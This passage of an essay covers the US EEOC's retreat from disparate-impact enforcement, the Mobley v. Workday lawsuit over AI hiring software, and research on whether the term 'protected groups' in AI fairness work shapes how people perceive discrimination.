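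The EEOC also plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule. In a legal opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unlawful and their procedure for validating tests "incomprehensible", according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. If it becomes final, computer scientists who test whether a ratio is above 0.8 will be using a threshold that the EEOC has abandoned.

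### The loss of workforce data

In July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending a form that larger employers have had to file every year since 1966. The form records the number of workers by sex and race in ten broad job categories, and the EEOC has used it to decide where to investigate. The agency wrote that the data are "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws" and that collecting them is a heavy burden, as Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to stereotype workers and to discriminate in order to diversify. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, said it would undermine the agency's ability to protect workers.

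Jonathan Leonard (1984) compared tens of thousands of these forms and found that Black employment had grown faster at federal contractors than at similar firms without contracts. Without such data, it will be harder to tell whether the retreat from disparate impact hurts the groups it used to cover or reduces discrimination as the administration predicts.

### The states and other critics

In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. Their main legal argument is that Congress put disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president and federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes. They add that the rule is meant to address both unintended bias and well-disguised deliberate discrimination. The administration accepts only the second purpose. The attorneys general can also enforce their own states'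 laws, which the federal opinion doesn't affect.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, disputes the claim that the rule forces employers to favor some groups. She points out that the law covers workers of every race and both sexes and forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer can keep a test that measures what the job requires. In 2021 the EEOC used the rule to win a settlement for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire because of a test. Many of them had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the work.

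The two sides disagree partly over the factual question of whether employers respond to the threat of a lawsuit by improving their tests or by hiring according to race. The New Haven case shows that the second can happen. The experiments with fictitious applicants suggest it isn't the usual response at the first stage of hiring, since companies on average still contacted more white applicants than Black ones. The experiments don't cover promotions or senior jobs, where employers who want to change the racial makeup of their workforce might act differently. The administration's opinion cites court cases and legal scholars on this point, but no study of how often employers hire according to race in response to the threat of a lawsuit.

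For now, the retreat changes enforcement more than the law. The June opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Workers can still bring disparate impact cases themselves, but these are hard to bring alone because they require statistics about many applicants and experts to analyze them. Workers who would have needed the agency to build their cases will probably lose the most.

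### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants can sue even if the EEOC dismisses their charge, as Derek Mobley did. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications, and that every one rejected him. He filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed it in November 2022, and he sued Workday in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

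Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley first had to show that the law applied to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted his argument that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had handed part of their hiring to its software. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The case therefore depends on a kind of claim the federal government has stopped pursuing. The EEOC had supported Mobley in court when Burrows was its chair.

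In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. They will have to prove a significant disparity, the specific practice behind it, and a causal link between the two, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The order also describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant would normally never learn that this rating existed. Some of the court's description comes from answers Workday had to give because Mobley sued.

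Workday argued that the age discrimination law did not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). In June 2026 she also let claims under California law go ahead. The company denies discriminating and says its tools are not trained to use or identify traits such as race, age or disability. Even if that is true, a program can still disadvantage older people through other information, such as a graduation date.

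More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Mobley and the other plaintiffs are also asking to represent everyone affected by alleged discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability, a group that Workday says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, the company opposed this request and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000, because each employer decides whether to switch them on. By its count, the plaintiffs' statements describe rejections from 112 employers that had switched the features on and nearly 500 that had not.

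Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data that the company and others turned over don't include it. If so, the plaintiffs have a right not to suffer age discrimination but lack the data to prove that it happened. They could ask the people who joined the suit for their ages, but they would still need the ages of the applicants who did better. The court has not ruled on Workday's arguments.

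So far, protected status has given Mobley a hearing, some information about the software and the chance to find thousands of people with the same complaint. An applicant under 40 could not have brought the federal age claim. But more than five years after his charge to the EEOC, Mobley has not won a job or any money, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Lin will hear both of Workday's arguments on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group bringing the age claim, each member will have to sue alone, and will first have to find out which employers had the software switched on.

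## Whether the choice of word changes what people notice and do

Anyone who took "protected" to mean "safe" would misjudge Derek Mobley's position. Hampton thinks the label encourages this kind of mistake. Psychologists would have to study whether readers actually make it, because analyzing the word's meaning cannot settle that.

### What concealment would mean

The label "protected groups" hides discrimination if people who read it think discrimination against those groups is rarer, milder or closer to being solved than they would if the text used a different term.

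A fair test of whether "protected" hides oppression needs a neutral wording for comparison, such as plain "groups", and preferably some questions with known answers. Suppose researchers tell readers that employers reply to 25 of every 100 applications with distinctively white names, and ask them to guess the figure for equivalent applications with distinctively Black names, which was about 23 in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. If readers who see "protected" guess 22 and readers who see "oppressed" guess 10, the words have different effects, but "oppressed" has led people to overestimate the gap and "protected" hasn't hidden it. Hampton could object that callbacks are only one of the many connected barriers that Frye compares to the wires of a birdcage. To address this, researchers could also ask about wealth, health or prison, where the gaps are larger.

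"Protected" might also mislead by making certain groups seem to need protection from outside. Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten (2024) mention this criticism in *Challenging "Subgroup Fairness"* and credit it to Hampton, although she wrote mainly that the protection doesn't exist. Readers misled in the way Hampton describes would think women are already safe, while readers misled in the other way would think women are helpless. Both criticisms could be right about different readers, and the two mistakes might partly cancel out in an average of readers' responses.

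Wording can affect how much mistreatment people report, though the direction is hard to predict. A comparison based on two national surveys found that people reported more everyday mistreatment when the question used the term "unfair treatment", but more major mistreatment when it used "discrimination".

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have changed only the phrase "protected group" or "protected class" in a text. Researchers could do this fairly easily by writing four versions of a one-page summary of a bias audit, like those New York City requires. The versions would report the same hiring rates but refer to "protected groups", "disadvantaged groups", "oppressed groups" or just "groups". Each participant would read one randomly chosen version and then estimate how often employers discriminate, how much harm this does and how far the law has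 already dealt with it. To test whether the word affects what people do, the researchers could give participants a small budget to divide between investigating the hiring tool and fixing an unrelated fault.

The experiment would need many people, because changing one word probably has a small effect. Psychologists often measure effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much people's answers vary. Researchers would need about 390 readers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 per version for a difference of 0.1.

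Researchers should test programmers separately from the general public, since they may read "protected" as the name of a column. They could test programmers more realistically by renaming a variable in a fairness toolkit for half of its users, then comparing the number of groups each half checked and gaps each half reported.

Finding a difference in such experiments would be good evidence for Hampton's claim. Finding none would be weaker evidence against it, because reading a page once is different from using a word at work for ten years.

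### Companies that advertise their fairness

The closest evidence that signs of protection can mislead people comes from research on employers. Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013) ran six experiments, reported in *Presumed Fair*, to test whether diversity policies, training and awards make white people and men think that a company treats minorities and women fairly, even when it doesn't.

In the largest study, 245 white adults read either a diversity statement or an ordinary mission statement from an invented investment company. Some then learned that the company had promoted 28 percent of its white employees and 10 percent of its minority employees, while others saw equal promotion rates or no figures. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the company's fairness to minorities at an average of 4.63 after the diversity statement and 4.33 after the mission statement, a difference of 0.21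 standard deviations. The promotion figures had a much larger effect, with an average rating of 5.25 when promotion rates were equal and 3.88 when they were unequal. Among participants who saw unequal rates, the effect of the diversity statement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The next experiment gave clearer evidence that a sign of fairness can outweigh the facts. Sixty-six white men saw a list of 20 male and 20 female job applicants with matching qualifications, then a shortlist of seven men and three women, which easily fails the four-fifths rule. Some had read that the company's managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success", and the others had read that it was called "Fostering Employee Success". Those who had read about the women's course rated the company as fairer to women (5.65 against 5.05) and said they would be less likely to side with women who sued it (2.57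 against 3.23).

In another experiment, changing a single sentence in a news article affected how valid readers found a discrimination claim. Sixty-one white men read a shortened New York Times article about a real sex discrimination lawsuit against the drug company Novartis. One version mentioned that Working Mother magazine had named Novartis one of the country's 100 best companies. Men who read that version rated the validity of the women's case 4.22 on average, compared with 4.87 among men who read the other version, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations.

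Kaiser and colleagues also asked 53 white people with management experience to list what their own company did for either diversity or the environment. Those who listed diversity measures then rated a Black employee's discrimination complaint as less legitimate than those who listed environmental measures did (3.50 against 4.86).

The size of these effects is doubtful. The four experiments with 39 to 66 participants found effects of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations, while the two with 150 and 245 participants found effects of 0.2 to 0.4. Small studies often overestimate effects, partly because they have to find a large effect to look convincing enough to publish. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth.

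No other team appears to have repeated these experiments exactly, but several have run similar ones. *Multicolored blindfolds* (2017) reports three studies in which both white people and racial minorities thought companies with multicultural policies were fairer to minorities, even when the facts pointed to discrimination. They also took discrimination claims against those companies less seriously. *It's fair for us*, by Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, found the same pattern among women judging how companies treated women. Three of its researchers had also worked on the original study. The Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination* describes an experiment in which diversity awards reassured Latino participants who thought society was generally just, but had no effect on those who doubted it.

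At least one related finding failed to replicate, according to FORRT's *Social identity contingencies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The original 2008 study found that signs of fairness increased trust in workplaces with few minorities among Black participants but not among white ones.

This research makes it plausible that a reassuring word could lead people to doubt discrimination. But a company's diversity policy makes a claim about that company, which gives people at least a weak reason to expect better treatment there. The phrase "protected groups" in a research paper makes no claim about any company. It seems most likely to reassure people in an audit summary or an employer's policy, where readers could take it as a sign that somebody is looking after applicants.

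### Describing the same gap in different words

Other psychologists have tested the effect of wording directly, though not with the phrase "protected groups." Pia Dietze and Maureen Craig (2021) showed 1,780 Americans in a national sample an infographic that described economic inequality either as poor people having less or as rich people having more. They then asked how likely people were to share it or join a protest about inequality. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.05 for the version about the poor and 2.75 for the version about the rich. People who saw the version about the poor also considered the inequality slightly more unjust. A later experiment with 1,047 people had a similar result (3.61 against 3.36). In both experiments, the wording accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's answers.

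Dietze and Craig also tested headlines on Facebook. One described poor Americans as living up to 15 years less than rich ones, and another described rich Americans as living up to 15 years longer than poor ones. The headline about the poor reached 2.7 percent more people in the first test but less than 1 percent more in the second. These figures are hard to interpret because Facebook's secret algorithm determines how far an advertisement spreads.

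The wider research has more mixed results. Malapally, Methner and colleagues (2025), in *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, reviewed 71 experiments with about 20,000 participants, not counting the Facebook users. Many of the effects had been tested only once, and others appeared in some studies but not in later ones. Describing a gap as a disadvantage sometimes made it seem less legitimate. In some studies but not others, it also made people think worse of the disadvantaged group. Malapally and colleagues conclude that neither description, advantage or disadvantage, is inherently better for challenging inequality.

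These experiments help more with the choice between "disadvantaged" and "privileged" than with "protected", because both versions they tested describe a gap between groups, which "protected" doesn't mention. But many readers will already know about the gap. *Chronic frames of social inequality* (2022) examined 18,349 newspaper articles, among other material, and found that journalists more often describe racial and gender inequality as the disadvantage of one group than as the advantage of another. Someone who regularly reads that women earn less is perhaps unlikely to forget it on seeing the word "protected".

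The experiment that comes closest to changing a single term concerned "white privilege". Quarles and Bozarth (2022), in *How the term "white privilege" affects participation, polarization, and content*, asked 924 Americans whether colleges should rename buildings named after people who had actively supported "racial inequality". For about half of the participants, the question used "white privilege" instead. Fewer white participants supported renaming when they saw that version, and those who still did were less likely to post a comment. Both white and non-white participants wrote more low-quality comments, such as personal attacks or complaints about the question.

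The two questions differ slightly in meaning, and a person could reasonably think that supporting racial inequality was worse than supporting white privilege. Some of the lost support may therefore be a reaction to that difference, though this would not easily explain the worse comments. The result fits Frye's remark that "oppression" repels people. But "white privilege", unlike "oppressed", names the group that benefits, so white readers might react less defensively to "oppressed", which describes other people.

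### What researchers in the field write about

Hampton was concerned more with researchers than with the public. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read four years of papers from FAccT and a similar conference, AIES. They recorded whether each paper dealt with concrete uses of AI or people's experience of it, how much it discussed the groups that AI harms, and whether it named those groups. They found that most papers had commendable aims but discussed the effects on marginalized groups only superficially.

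This supports Hampton's description of the field, but it can't show that vocabulary is the cause. Many of the papers were mathematical, and replacing "protected" with "oppressed" would not lead someone proving a theorem about groups A and B to start interviewing people. Real data about people's lives are also hard to get, and reviewers may prefer general methods to case studies. Researchers' interests may even influence the vocabulary, since those with little interest in particular groups have good reason to choose a term that covers all of them.

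A policy change would give better evidence. If one conference told its authors to stop writing "protected group" and a similar conference did not, researchers could compare papers from the two conferences before and after the change. If attention to people's experience grew only at the first conference, the change in wording would be a more likely cause, unless that conference had also begun to attract different authors.

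### What the alternatives assert

Without experiments on the phrase itself, writers have to compare the alternatives mainly by their meaning.

| Term | What it asserts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | A law forbids certain decisions based on the trait | Can suggest safety, and is wrong where no law applies |
| Sensitive | The trait needs careful handling | Leaves out who is worse off |
| Disadvantaged | The group has less of something, such as income or health | Needs figures, and leaves out the cause |
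| Marginalized | Others keep the group at the edge of social or economic life | Fits poorly where the group is central to the economy but badly paid |
| Vulnerable | The group is easier to harm than others | Can make the danger seem to come from the people themselves |
| Privileged and unprivileged | One group has an unearned advantage over the other | Requires a ranking, and can make the first group defensive |
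| Oppressed | A system of barriers keeps the group down | Requires a theory of oppression, and excludes some people the law covers |

AI Fairness 360, a widely used fairness toolkit that IBM released in 2018, uses "protected attribute" for the trait and divides people into "privileged" and "unprivileged" groups. Its documentation defines a privileged group as one that has historically had a systematic advantage. But in the toolkit's version of the COMPAS data, the default privileged groups are white people and women. Women presumably count as privileged there because they were rearrested less often than men, although few historians would say that American women have had a systematic advantage over men. In the toolkit's version of a German credit dataset, the privileged age group is people over 25, while the US age discrimination law protects people from 40 upward. In these defaults, "privileged"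 seems to mean only that a group does better in the data, so a programmer who trusts the documentation's definition will draw the wrong conclusion about history.

Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, uses "sensitive features" instead. According to its documentation, Fairlearn avoids "protected" because the word comes from anti-discrimination law and people also use the toolkit where those laws don't apply. "Sensitive" here means that designers should be alert to the feature, not that it is private or that a program must ignore it. Fairlearn's standard ratio divides the lowest group rate by the highest, so a programmer can use it without deciding who is privileged.

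"Sensitive" has its own ambiguity in Europe. As Grazioso and colleagues point out, EU data protection law lists special categories of personal data, often called sensitive data. The list includes ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. A European lawyer could therefore wrongly assume that "sensitive attributes" in a fairness report don't include sex.

"Privileged" may also annoy the people it describes. *Not All Inequalities Are Created Equal* reports that white Americans showed more signs of feeling threatened, including cardiovascular changes, when they read about and discussed racial inequality as white advantage rather than as Black disadvantage. This reaction is a drawback in a public report, but it hardly matters in code that only programmers read.

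"Vulnerable", a common term in research ethics, draws a criticism much like the one Decker and colleagues make of "protected". Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026), in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, discuss a journalist who asked one of them to use facial recognition to count the children in YouTube videos that families make for money. The journalist wanted evidence for stricter rules, but to produce it, a program would have to find the children's faces, guess their emotions and track them from video to video. This attempt to protect the children would expose them again.

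Martinez Pandiani and colleagues argue that everyone is vulnerable to some degree, and that circumstances put some people in more danger than others. They warn that when outsiders call a group vulnerable, they may treat its members as people to be rescued and ignore what they want. People who don't fit the usual picture of a vulnerable person may also be ignored. EU research funding forms ask whether a project involves vulnerable participants, and researchers may come to treat the question as a box to tick. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues prefer to talk about "vulnerabilizing" practices, which shifts attention from the people to whatever puts them in danger.

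An auditor could follow the same idea in plainer English and write "applicants whom the tool rejects more often". This phrase describes only what the audit measured and doesn't depend on a statute or a theory of oppression. It wouldn't work as a column heading, though, because nobody knows which applicants those are until the audit is finished.
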